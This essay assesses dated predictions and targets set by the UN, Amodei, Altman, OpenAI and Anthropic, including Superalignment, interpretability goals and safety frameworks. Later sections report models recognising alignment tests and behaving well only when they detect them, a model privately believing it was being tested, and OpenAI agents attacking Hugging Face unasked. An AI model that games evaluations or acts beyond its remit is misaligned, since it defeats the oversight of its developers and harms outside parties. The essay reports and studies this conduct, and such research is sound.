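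Governments are missing most of the targets. The United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) covers the 139 targets with enough data to show a trend. Of these, 15% are on track, 21% show moderate progress, 32% show marginal progress, 17% show none, and 15% have gone backwards since 2015. Hunger is one of the areas that got worse. The share of people who were undernourished rose from 7.7% in 2015 to 8.2% in 2024.

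As with the IEA's milestones, these figures don't show whether the goals changed anything. The best evidence on that is *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (Frank Biermann and colleagues, *Nature Sustainability*, 2022), a review of more than 3,000 studies. It found that the goals had some effect on politics, mostly on how people understand and talk about sustainable development, but rarely led to new laws or changes in government spending. If the theory is that goals change how officials talk, which changes laws and budgets, which in turn change lives, the evidence supports the first link but is thin on the second. However, the studies date from 2016 to early 2021, and some laws may have taken longer to pass.

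The goals' defenders can reply that the fair comparison is with a world without them. Since 2015 governments have faced a pandemic, more wars and heavier debts, and in 2025 aid from rich countries fell by 23%, the largest drop on record. Without the goals, the reversals might have been worse. Progress has also sped up in some areas, such as child marriage, which has declined about twice as fast over the past decade as in the decade before.

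This reply could be right, but the UN's evidence does not establish it. In *Key Messages: The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026*, the UN writes that progress on the goals "proves that purposeful global action transforms lives at scale", and the UN's regional information centre, in *SDGs* (2026), credits the goals with helping to improve the lives of a large share of humanity. Both cite changes since 2015, such as nearly a billion more people with safe drinking water, but many of those people might have got it without the goals. The UN also counts 134 countries that have met the target for child mortality, including some, such as Japan, that were already well below the limit in 2015. Comparisons over time can also count against the goals, since extreme poverty fell much faster between 1990 and 2015 than it has since.

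In contribution analysis, an evaluator looks for results that would be hard to explain if the goals had never existed. The clearest is the growth in data on the goals' indicators. In 2016 the UN had figures for about half of the indicators, and by 2026 for nearly all, while the number of data points rose from about 330,000 to more than 3 million. Without the goals, statisticians would have had little reason to collect figures for that particular list. Better data let outsiders see which promises governments are breaking, though they do not reduce hunger by themselves.

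The goals include no rule for what should happen when governments fall behind. The UN has responded to the shortfall by calling for a "decisive final push". The task, it writes, "is not to discover the path" but to find the collective will to take it. The figures on childbirth give some reason to doubt this. Skilled health workers attended 80% of births in 2015 and 87% in 2025, which puts the world on track for its target of 90% by 2030. But maternal deaths fell only from 228 per 100,000 births in 2015 to 197 in 2023, and would now have to fall by 14.8% a year to meet the 2030 target of 70. Perhaps the care is often poor, or the deaths are concentrated among women whom no health worker reaches. In either case, governments could meet the target for attended births and still miss the one for deaths.

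## "Machines of Loving Grace": the predictions in a company leader's essay

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, is one of the best-known visions of a good future with AI. It sketches the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives, assuming that everything goes right. Amodei thought that specifics would help the debate more than cautious generalities, so he offered figures: cancer deaths down by 95%, people living to 150, and poor countries' economies growing by 20% a year. Almost all of his predictions are timed from the arrival of powerful AI.

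### Powerful AI and what would slow it down

Amodei defines powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, so it can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, more skilfully than the best people in the world. It works on its own for days or weeks at a time, and it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Its developer can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or as a team. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

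Amodei rejects both the idea that such a country would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine adds to output, and the answer depends on what else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei applies the same reasoning to intelligence, asking how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

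Amodei names five factors that can limit what powerful AI achieves. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, so experiments on them take time. Data may be scarce, as in particle physics, where there are many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even a huge gain in computing power extends predictions about them only slightly. Laws, habits and governments rule out many shortcuts. Physics sets limits that nobody can break. Amodei expects these factors to hold powerful AI back at first, but he expects it to get around most of them over time, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace slow experiments on animals.

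### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei's central prediction is a "compressed 21st century", in which biologists and AI make 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10. He argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He thinks many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast, because the same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets and years later than they could have. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general editing tool. He also thinks most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He predicts a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because some experiments have to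 follow others.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because a biologist in 1990 could have studied thousands of oddities in bacteria and had no easy way of knowing which one would matter. A smarter biologist might have guessed better, but might still have had to test a great many of them.

Faster discovery isn't enough either. Suppose a drug takes three years to find and seven to test. If AI makes discovery ten times faster but doesn't speed up testing, the total falls from ten years to 7.3. If testing also shrinks to one year, the total is 1.3 years, which is close to the speed-up Amodei predicts. So his prediction depends heavily on how much faster clinical trials can become.

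Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and he points out that regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months. The statistics partly support him. By the standard formula, a trial needs roughly 10,000 patients in each group to reliably detect that a drug raises survival from 50% to 52%, but only about 20 in each group to detect a rise from 50% to 90%. But a trial that small would miss most rare side effects, and measuring five-year survival would still take five years.

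Some of his figures also go further than the trends he cites. He writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year, which puts the world on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, deaths would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100. A 95% fall would take almost 150 years, which is more progress than a compressed century would deliver at the current pace. He supports a doubled lifespan by noting that life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, though he admits that most of the gain came from preventing early deaths, mainly in childhood, rather than from slowing ageing.

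He says that growth of 20% a year would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person, roughly $13,000, in 5 to 10 years, but it would take about ten. Starting from his figure of $2,000 a head, income would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, before allowing for population growth.

### Dated, conditional and open claims

| Claim | Deadline | Kind |
|---|---|---|
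| Cancer deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more | 5–10 years after powerful AI | Conditional |
| Doctors can prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases | Same | Conditional |
| Human lifespan doubles to 150 | Same | Conditional |
| Most mental illness is curable | Same | Conditional |
| About half of AI's health benefits reach even the poorest countries | Same | Conditional |
| Poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year | Same | Conditional, and a "dream scenario" rather than a forecast |
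| Democracies gain a durable lead over autocracies | None | Open |
| AI makes courts more impartial | None | Open |
| People find meaning in a world where AI does most work | None | Open |

None of these claims is dated. Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", but "could" is compatible with any later year. He also imagined achieving the whole health list 7 to 12 years after he wrote, which would be between 2031 and 2036, but only on what he called an aggressive timeline. (Company leaders do set dates elsewhere, as Amodei has for research into how AI models work internally and Altman has in *The Gentle Singularity*.)

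A conditional prediction can still be a good one if people agree on when its condition is met, but they may not agree on when powerful AI has arrived. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June that powerful AI was likely if current trends continued "for only a year or two longer", so by his account it had not yet arrived. A mathematician might disagree, because proving unsolved theorems is one of Amodei's examples of what powerful AI can do, and Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reported in September that AI had solved several open problems in mathematics. Biologists and chemists had seen much less acceleration. The phrase "most relevant fields" in Amodei's definition doesn't specify how many fields are enough or who picks them.

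Suppose that by 2036 cancer deaths have fallen by 40%. The mathematician, who started the clock in 2026, concludes that the prediction failed. A biologist who started it in 2030 gives it four more years. A defender could also argue that powerful AI would have cured cancer by now, so the clock can't have started, which would make the prediction impossible to disprove. To prevent this, someone other than an AI company would have to choose a test in advance for when the clock starts, and the test couldn't depend on medical progress. For instance, the clock might start when AI systems beat specialists at an agreed set of month-long remote projects in ten fields.

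AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* scores 18 of the essay's predictions from 0 to 100 by how far the world has moved towards them, without regard to timing. On November 30, 2026, the average was 17.9, with infectious disease at 31 and economic growth in poor countries at 5. Because the scores measure only progress so far, a low one isn't evidence that Amodei was wrong. The site describes the scores as its own judgement, and another scorer might give quite different numbers.

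The lifespan claim would be hard to test even if everyone agreed on when the ten years start. Amodei concedes in a footnote that scientists might double the human lifespan within ten years and not know it yet. Nobody will have lived to 150 by then. Researchers would need a biological measurement that reliably predicts how long people will live. Amodei wants one that withstands Goodhart's law, meaning that a drug couldn't improve the measurement without slowing ageing.

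### Governance, work and meaning

Amodei is much less confident about politics. He sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he thinks it will favour health, because it can help both sides of a conflict and is useful for propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposes that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that support it. At best this might produce an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed, in which democracies keep the upper hand.

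This is the essay's clearest transition path, with actors, steps and a rough order, but there is no measure for its outcome. The medical chapters include measurable outcomes but far less detail about who has to do what. Amodei describes the rest of the politics chapter, on fairer courts and better public services, as "somewhat vague ideas".

The chapter on work and meaning is short, which Amodei attributes to "a lack of clear answers". As long as AI can do only 90% of a job, he expects people to become more productive at the remaining 10%. Eventually, he thinks, AI will be too good and too cheap for that to continue, and society will need another way to distribute wealth. He mentions a universal basic income and an economy of AI systems that gives resources to people, and says that every option has many possible problems. He thinks people get meaning mostly from relationships, and points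 out that many already enjoy video games or cycling without being the best at either. This argument about human nature is sensible, but it doesn't include a prediction that an observer could check in 2040.

### The bottlenecks in 2026

The medical predictions depend on how quickly AI can get around slow experiments and trials. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, provides the best evidence so far on where research now gets stuck. It draws on 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini, a catalogue of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 American and British scientists. On average the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved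 to later stages such as experiments and data collection.

Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking what it produces. For someone who saves seven hours, that's more than an hour and three-quarters. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but to check a prediction about a protein, biologists may have to make the protein and test it in a living system. Gamble (2026) writes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that in physical fields, checking the output is the experiment. About half of the scientists also said that AI encouraged them towards safer projects, which matters for Amodei's argument because he thinks many great discoveries began as projects that few people found promising.

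These are scientists' own estimates. The respondents came from online panels, so keen AI users may be overrepresented, and nobody assessed the quality of the untested hypotheses. However, a study of OpenAI's customers is consistent with these estimates. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. They also report that 98% of survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) rightly notes that this measures expectations. The 250 respondents estimated how much sooner AI would lead to a hypothetical discovery that would take ten years without it.

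Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes the work of the microbiologist José Penadés and his team, who spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Given the problem in 2024, the company's Co-Scientist system returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the top one was the team's own unpublished answer. Starting with that idea would have saved them years. They would still have had to prove it, though, and a team that didn't already know the answer would have had four other explanations to consider.

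None of this refutes Amodei, who predicted that slow experiments and missing data would hold AI back at first, and who says today's systems are not yet powerful AI. People disagree about whether intelligence can remove these obstacles. In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and Amodei guessed that with better drugs, trials might take a year. Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. The case of measles partly supports her view. A good vaccine has existed for decades, but according to a November 2026 headline on AI Progress Tracker, the United States, Mexico and Bolivia have lost their measles elimination status, even as measles deaths reached a historic low. Amodei did foresee that some people would refuse beneficial technology,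 and called this a difficult problem.

One way to tell who is right is to track how long drugs designed with AI take to get from first proposal to approval. A steep fall in that time as the models improve would support Amodei's view, while growth only in the number of candidate drugs would support Teslo's.

### What Amodei has written since

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) repeated his definition of powerful AI and wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, or much further. *The Adolescence of Technology* is about the risks of AI, which the civilisation described in the 2024 essay had already dealt with. He also seems to expect faster progress in AI itself than he did in 2024, when he thought AI would probably help to build better AI, but with less effect than people might imagine. Lockwood, on a personal website, quotes him as writing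 that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its successor.

His June essay supplied some of the missing steps. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he suggested reforming agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, which approves American medicines, so that drugs discovered by AI reach patients sooner. He also wanted the government to test the most advanced models and block any that were unsafe, as it does with aircraft. He had become more specific and more worried about work. The financial platform LongPort reported that he said AI could replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period has already begun, although "could" again leaves room for argument about whether the prediction was right.

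The largest change came in September, when Amodei proposed in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI companies slow their most advanced research (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*). His two reasons were that AI systems were now helping to build their successors across the industry, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without anyone asking them to (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In 2024 he had wanted democracies to develop AI quickly to stay ahead, which is hard to reconcile with a slowdown unless rivals slow down as well. A slowdown wouldn't contradict any of his medical predictions, because it would only delay the date from which they are counted, but that delay would matter a great deal to people who are ill now.

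### Who gets to describe the future?

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett argues that company leaders use such essays to seek authority over which futures people regard as possible. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which relates a text's wording and omissions to its writer's position, to compare Amodei's essay with Altman's much shorter *The Intelligence Age*, published a few weeks earlier. The analysis finds the same four moves in both. Each writer rejects the role of prophet or hype merchant but then makes sweeping prophecies. Each presents advanced AI as the next stage of history, admits to risks without letting them change the conclusion, and makes AI companies seem indispensable while hardly mentioning that they are businesses. Since competitors have good reason to sound different, Barkett attributes the similarity largely to the position the two men share.

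On this account, the harm is that other futures go unconsidered. Options such as a slower pace or different people in charge "simply do not appear", so nobody argues against them. People in poor countries appear as beneficiaries but have no part in choosing the goal.

Parts of this reading don't fit Amodei's text. Barkett says that Amodei's concessions don't affect his conclusions, but Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up instead of a hundredfold one because of the bottlenecks, and he makes no firm prediction in the chapter on democracy because of his doubts. Barkett treats "eternal 1991" as a promise of permanent victory, but Amodei wrote that the triumph of liberal democracy is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". The phrase "maybe 1000x", which Barkett attributes to Amodei, isn't in the essay. Amodei also invited experts in several fields to write a better version.

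The best reply to Barkett is that numbers make a writer easier to contradict. Teslo could dispute a one-year trial and a website can score a predicted 95% fall in cancer, but "widespread flourishing" would be hard to dispute or score. This doesn't answer the charge that the 2024 essay omits alternatives, though. In it, Amodei wrote that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable", and he didn't consider a slower pace. Two years later he was proposing one. He could say that the evidence had changed, and Ball's account suggests that he does, but he could have discussed a slower pace in 2024.

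### The five questions

Amodei does well at naming properties that can be measured. Health agencies already count cancer deaths. He also suggests the goal that people in poor countries should be healthier 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives than people in rich countries were in 2024, which the agencies could check with existing statistics.

He sets no milestones within the decade after powerful AI arrives, but his argument implies one. If biologists now make about one major discovery a year and AI multiplies that rate by ten, they should be making about ten a year soon after powerful AI arrives, long before cancer deaths could fall by 95%. A panel of biologists could list the past discoveries that qualify as major, so that later judges could compare new ones with them.

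Amodei's path for medicine runs from AI-directed experiments to new tools, then to better drugs, quick trials and worldwide distribution. He gives reasons for each step, but the weakest are for distribution, where he mostly hopes that governments, charities and companies will make the effort. He says he could easily be wrong but doesn't say what would convince him that he was. He writes that "Everyone (including AI companies!)" must act, without assigning the work to anyone in particular. The June 2026 essay at least assigns some of the work to Congress and the drug regulator.

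## Dated targets and thresholds set by AI companies

*Machines of Loving Grace* dates its predictions from the arrival of powerful AI, but AI companies and their leaders have also set calendar dates, some for AI capabilities and others for alignment.

| Target | Set in | Deadline | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that do real cognitive work | June 2025 | 2025 | Capability |
| AI that works out novel insights | June 2025 | 2026 | Capability |
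| Robots that do tasks in the real world | June 2025 | 2027 | Capability |
| An automated AI research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Capability |
| An automated AI researcher | October 2025 | March 2028 | Capability |
| Solving the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 | Alignment |
| Tools that reliably detect most problems inside AI models | April 2025 | 2027 | Alignment |

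### Altman's expectations for 2025, 2026 and 2027

The first three targets come from *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay on Altman's blog. A singularity here is a point after which technology advances too fast for anyone to foresee the results. The futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise the idea in a 2005 book (Fortune, 2026). Altman thought the process had begun and that people would find it manageable. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote. Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, then disputes much of the essay.

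Altman's item for 2025 was the arrival of agents that could do real cognitive work, which he said had already happened by June. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Such agents did exist, but even OpenAI, his own company, took a while to rely on them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows that the company's median researcher still used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026, but used more than $600 worth a day by mid-August.

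Altman expected systems that could work out novel insights to arrive in 2026. Zeff (2025) pointed out in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have ‘novel insights’ next year* that Altman's essays often hint at what OpenAI is working on. His prediction came true in October 2026, when OpenAI released a collection of new mathematical results from an internal model, many of them with formal versions of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The prediction was still met, because Altman had not specified how many insights he expected, how important they would be or how much help people could give, so a single correct and original proof would have been enough.

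Altman wrote only that robots "may" arrive in 2027. Robots have welded cars in factories for decades, so he must have meant something more general. If a robot can unload the dishwasher in a kitchen it has never seen but breaks one plate in ten, his supporters and critics will probably disagree about whether it counts.

Altman also proposed that developers solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. By solving alignment he meant robustly guaranteeing that AI systems will pursue what people collectively want over the long term. He gave years for other developments but not for this step, on which all the benefits in the essay depend. Mowshowitz mainly objects that Altman tries to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by default it will not be.

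### The research intern

Altman announced the two research goals in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The best evidence on this came two months later in a sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). OpenAI estimated the share of tasks assigned by researchers that its agents finished without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

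A month after OpenAI declared its intern ready for some tasks lasting days, agents were finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. OpenAI can reply that its definition allows for human direction, and that interns usually need some. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. But OpenAI set the target and decided for itself whether it had met it, and someone who thinks an intern should finish most day-long tasks alone could conclude from the same figures that it had not.

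The rise from 23% to 46% is also hard to interpret because researchers changed which tasks they delegated. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If researchers delegated equal numbers of each, agents would succeed at 52% overall. If researchers then noticed the difference and made three-quarters of their requests training-run checks, the success rate would rise to about 65% even if the agents were no better. Testing agents on the same tasks every month would avoid this problem.

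OpenAI's other figures measure how much people use agents. In October its researchers ran agents for an average of 5.7 workdays each day, counting eight hours of running time as a workday. eWeek rightly noted that an earlier figure of this kind shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Some researchers told OpenAI that agents have poor research judgement and produce "AI slop".

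OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision to advance both AI and alignment. As with the arrival of powerful AI, people will argue about whether the goal has been met unless outsiders choose the test beforehand. For example, they could keep fifty research projects secret until 2028 and count the goal as met if OpenAI's system completes forty of them to the standard of a good human researcher.

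OpenAI admits that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. The company has set a month for a major step towards RSI, but no date by which it expects to know how to make RSI safe.

### Superalignment

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would try to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. They argued that existing methods depend on people being able to judge what an AI system does, which people could not do reliably for a system much smarter than they are.

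The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align stronger systems. This required three things:

1. **A training method that works when people can't judge the answers.** AI systems would help people to evaluate other AI systems.
2. **A way to check the result.** The team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
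3. **A test of the checks themselves.** The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

The third comes close to a failure condition. If researchers plant a dangerous flaw in a model and their checks miss it, they have good reason not to trust those checks on a model whose flaws they don't know.

OpenAI also set a standard for the success of the whole project, requiring in a footnote "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community" that the problem had been solved. This standard is vague because it is unclear exactly who belongs to that community or how many of its members would have to agree. But it left the judgment to people outside the company, which makes it stricter than the rule OpenAI later used for its research intern.

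OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike publicly criticized the company for prioritizing products over safety. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be spread over four years. About half a dozen unnamed people who knew the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to that amount.

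One of them added that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still claimed to be on schedule. The pledge was also for 20% of OpenAI's 2023 supply, which would be only 2% of the total if that supply later grew tenfold.

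OpenAI kept the central idea of the 2023 plan after disbanding the team. It now argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, so the plan has partly become a reason to pursue the 2028 capability goal.

### Detecting most problems by 2027

Interpretability research tries to work out what an AI model is doing from the numbers inside it rather than from what it writes. In April 2025, Amodei argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that nobody could stop AI progress but that people could steer it, partly by choosing the order in which they build things, and he wanted interpretability to come early. His goal for 2027, as the news site AiNews reported in *Anthropic CEO*, was tools that can "reliably detect most model problems".

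Researchers can't tell whether a tool finds most of the problems in a model in real use, because they can't count the problems that nobody has found. They can instead test the tool on problems planted on purpose, as the Superalignment team intended. If one group trains 100 models, each with a different hidden flaw, and a second group's tools find 80 of the flaws, those tools detect most problems of that kind. Flaws that arise by accident might still be harder to find than planted ones.

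*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes progress on this kind of test. One language model turns a snapshot of a model's internal numbers into a sentence or two of English, and a second tries to rebuild the numbers from the English alone. The two train together until the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, which is possible only if the English carries much of the same information. AI agents with this tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. During safety checks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this.

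Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding AI models by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to catch misaligned thinking that models don't put into words, and to find the causes of bad behaviour after it happens. One reason is that Anthropic's newest models are much better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less.

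Amodei's goal could still be met after this shift, perhaps sooner, because a team can concentrate on detecting problems without fully understanding the model, much as a doctor can detect most heart disease without fully understanding the heart. But more of what newer models do may be hidden from the people who inspect them, so the goal has probably become harder since he set it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues, reported that Google DeepMind's team made a similar move a year earlier, from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly. The essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour can offer high reliability, so developers should combine several imperfect methods. If that is right, Amodei's goal is too ambitious in requiring reliable detection.

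### Why were the capability targets easier to score?

Alignment has no agreed measure. No number of honest answers can show that an AI system will never deceive anyone, whereas one correct proof is enough to show that it can do original mathematics. Capable models can also recognise a test and behave well to pass it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0% when Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but rose to about 8% after researchers weakened the model's internal signal that it was being tested.

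Good behaviour in current models may also be weak evidence of how stronger systems will behave. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. The Superalignment team's target concerned superintelligence, which nobody can test before it exists.

A missing measure cannot be the whole explanation, because companies also set dates for capabilities that are hard to measure, as OpenAI did with its research intern. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A missing measure also doesn't explain why OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment team the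 20% of computing power it had promised. Computing power is one of the easiest things in the industry to count, and providing it required no scientific breakthrough.

Incentives explain the missing computing power better. A more capable model brings in customers, and an automated researcher helps a company build the next model before its rivals do. An alignment team competes for the same chips and may find reasons to delay a release. On this account, companies work hardest on the goals that make them money and announce success as soon as they can defend the claim.

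Incentives don't explain everything either. OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to promise a solution to alignment in four years. In the summer of 2026, it paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Incentives also can't explain the 0% on Anthropic's tests, because the researchers were looking for misbehaviour and their test stopped detecting it.

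Nobody can score a target such as "solve alignment", mainly because there is no measure for it, but incentives better explain why companies neglect smaller alignment targets that they could score. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes public tests for ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery of users and violations of privacy. Working on its own, Claude found ways to improve models' scores on all ten without making the models less capable. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", but it can measure these failures now. It could promise, for example, that by the end of 2027 its models will reveal private information in fewer than 1% of cases on a test that outsiders write and keep secret. If companies begin to make such promises as the tests improve, measurement was probably the main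 obstacle, but if the tests improve and companies still make no such promises, incentives will look like the better explanation.

### Safety frameworks as failure conditions

Safety frameworks are the closest thing AI companies publish to failure conditions. In a framework, a company lists dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and commits to having safeguards in place once a model reaches that threshold.

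The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "high" and a "critical" threshold. OpenAI must not release a model that reaches the "high" threshold without strong safeguards. If a model reaches the "critical" threshold, OpenAI should halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. An internal committee reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee.

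One of OpenAI's critical thresholds for AI self-improvement is an agent that does research better than any human scientist. Another is making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as they used to on clearly defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate gives a rough sense of scale but isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI's thresholds clearly overlap with its own plans, because its goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher and a somewhat better one would be a reason to stop.

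On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, so it had to apply its framework. It let work on Astra continue but required researchers to run the model in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power they used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. They made up about 85% of that fall by using more on other models, so their total use hardly changed.

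This shows that a threshold can change a company's behavior within days. The wording also matters. Because the evidence was preliminary and Astra only "may" have reached the threshold, OpenAI could choose something milder than a halt. A stricter framework would specify how likely it must be that a model has reached the threshold before the company has to act. Restricting one model mostly freed chips for work on others, which is a further weakness if the worry is the pace of AI in general.

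Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic made a bigger change. In its first framework, in 2023, it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its rivals were doing, and put more weight on publishing safety plans and regular risk reports. Outsiders can at least dispute those reports. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in October, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that METR had questioned the method behind one of them.

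Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development. That may be true, but the same argument applied in 2023, when the company made the promise. A better reason to revise frameworks in general is that the early thresholds were guesses, written before anyone had seen the models they would apply to. Companies could keep the ability to correct bad thresholds without being able to escape good ones, for instance by applying any looser rule only to models whose training begins at least a year after they announce it.

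Even a perfect framework would only specify what to avoid. A company could avoid crossing any threshold by closing down, but then it would make no products that improve people's lives. Capability targets don't fill this gap, because reaching one may change little in people's lives. For decades people treated the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human in conversation, as a great milestone. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) observes that when AI systems passed the popular version of the test, daily life mostly went on as before.

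## Imagined futures tied to forecasts: the worldbuilding contest and AI Pathways

Nonprofits have also tied visions of the future to specific years, often in stories. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, offered up to $100,000 in prizes for accounts of a good world in 2045. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, which promotes hopeful uses of new technology, published two stories about 2035 and had forecasters estimate the chances of some of the milestones in them.

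### A contest to imagine 2045

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) thought the media showed almost nothing but dystopias, and hoped detailed positive worlds would inspire people to steer AI towards something better. Its *Worldbuilding competition* lists the assumptions every entrant had to accept. It is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady, if uneasy, balance of power. There have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future looks bright.

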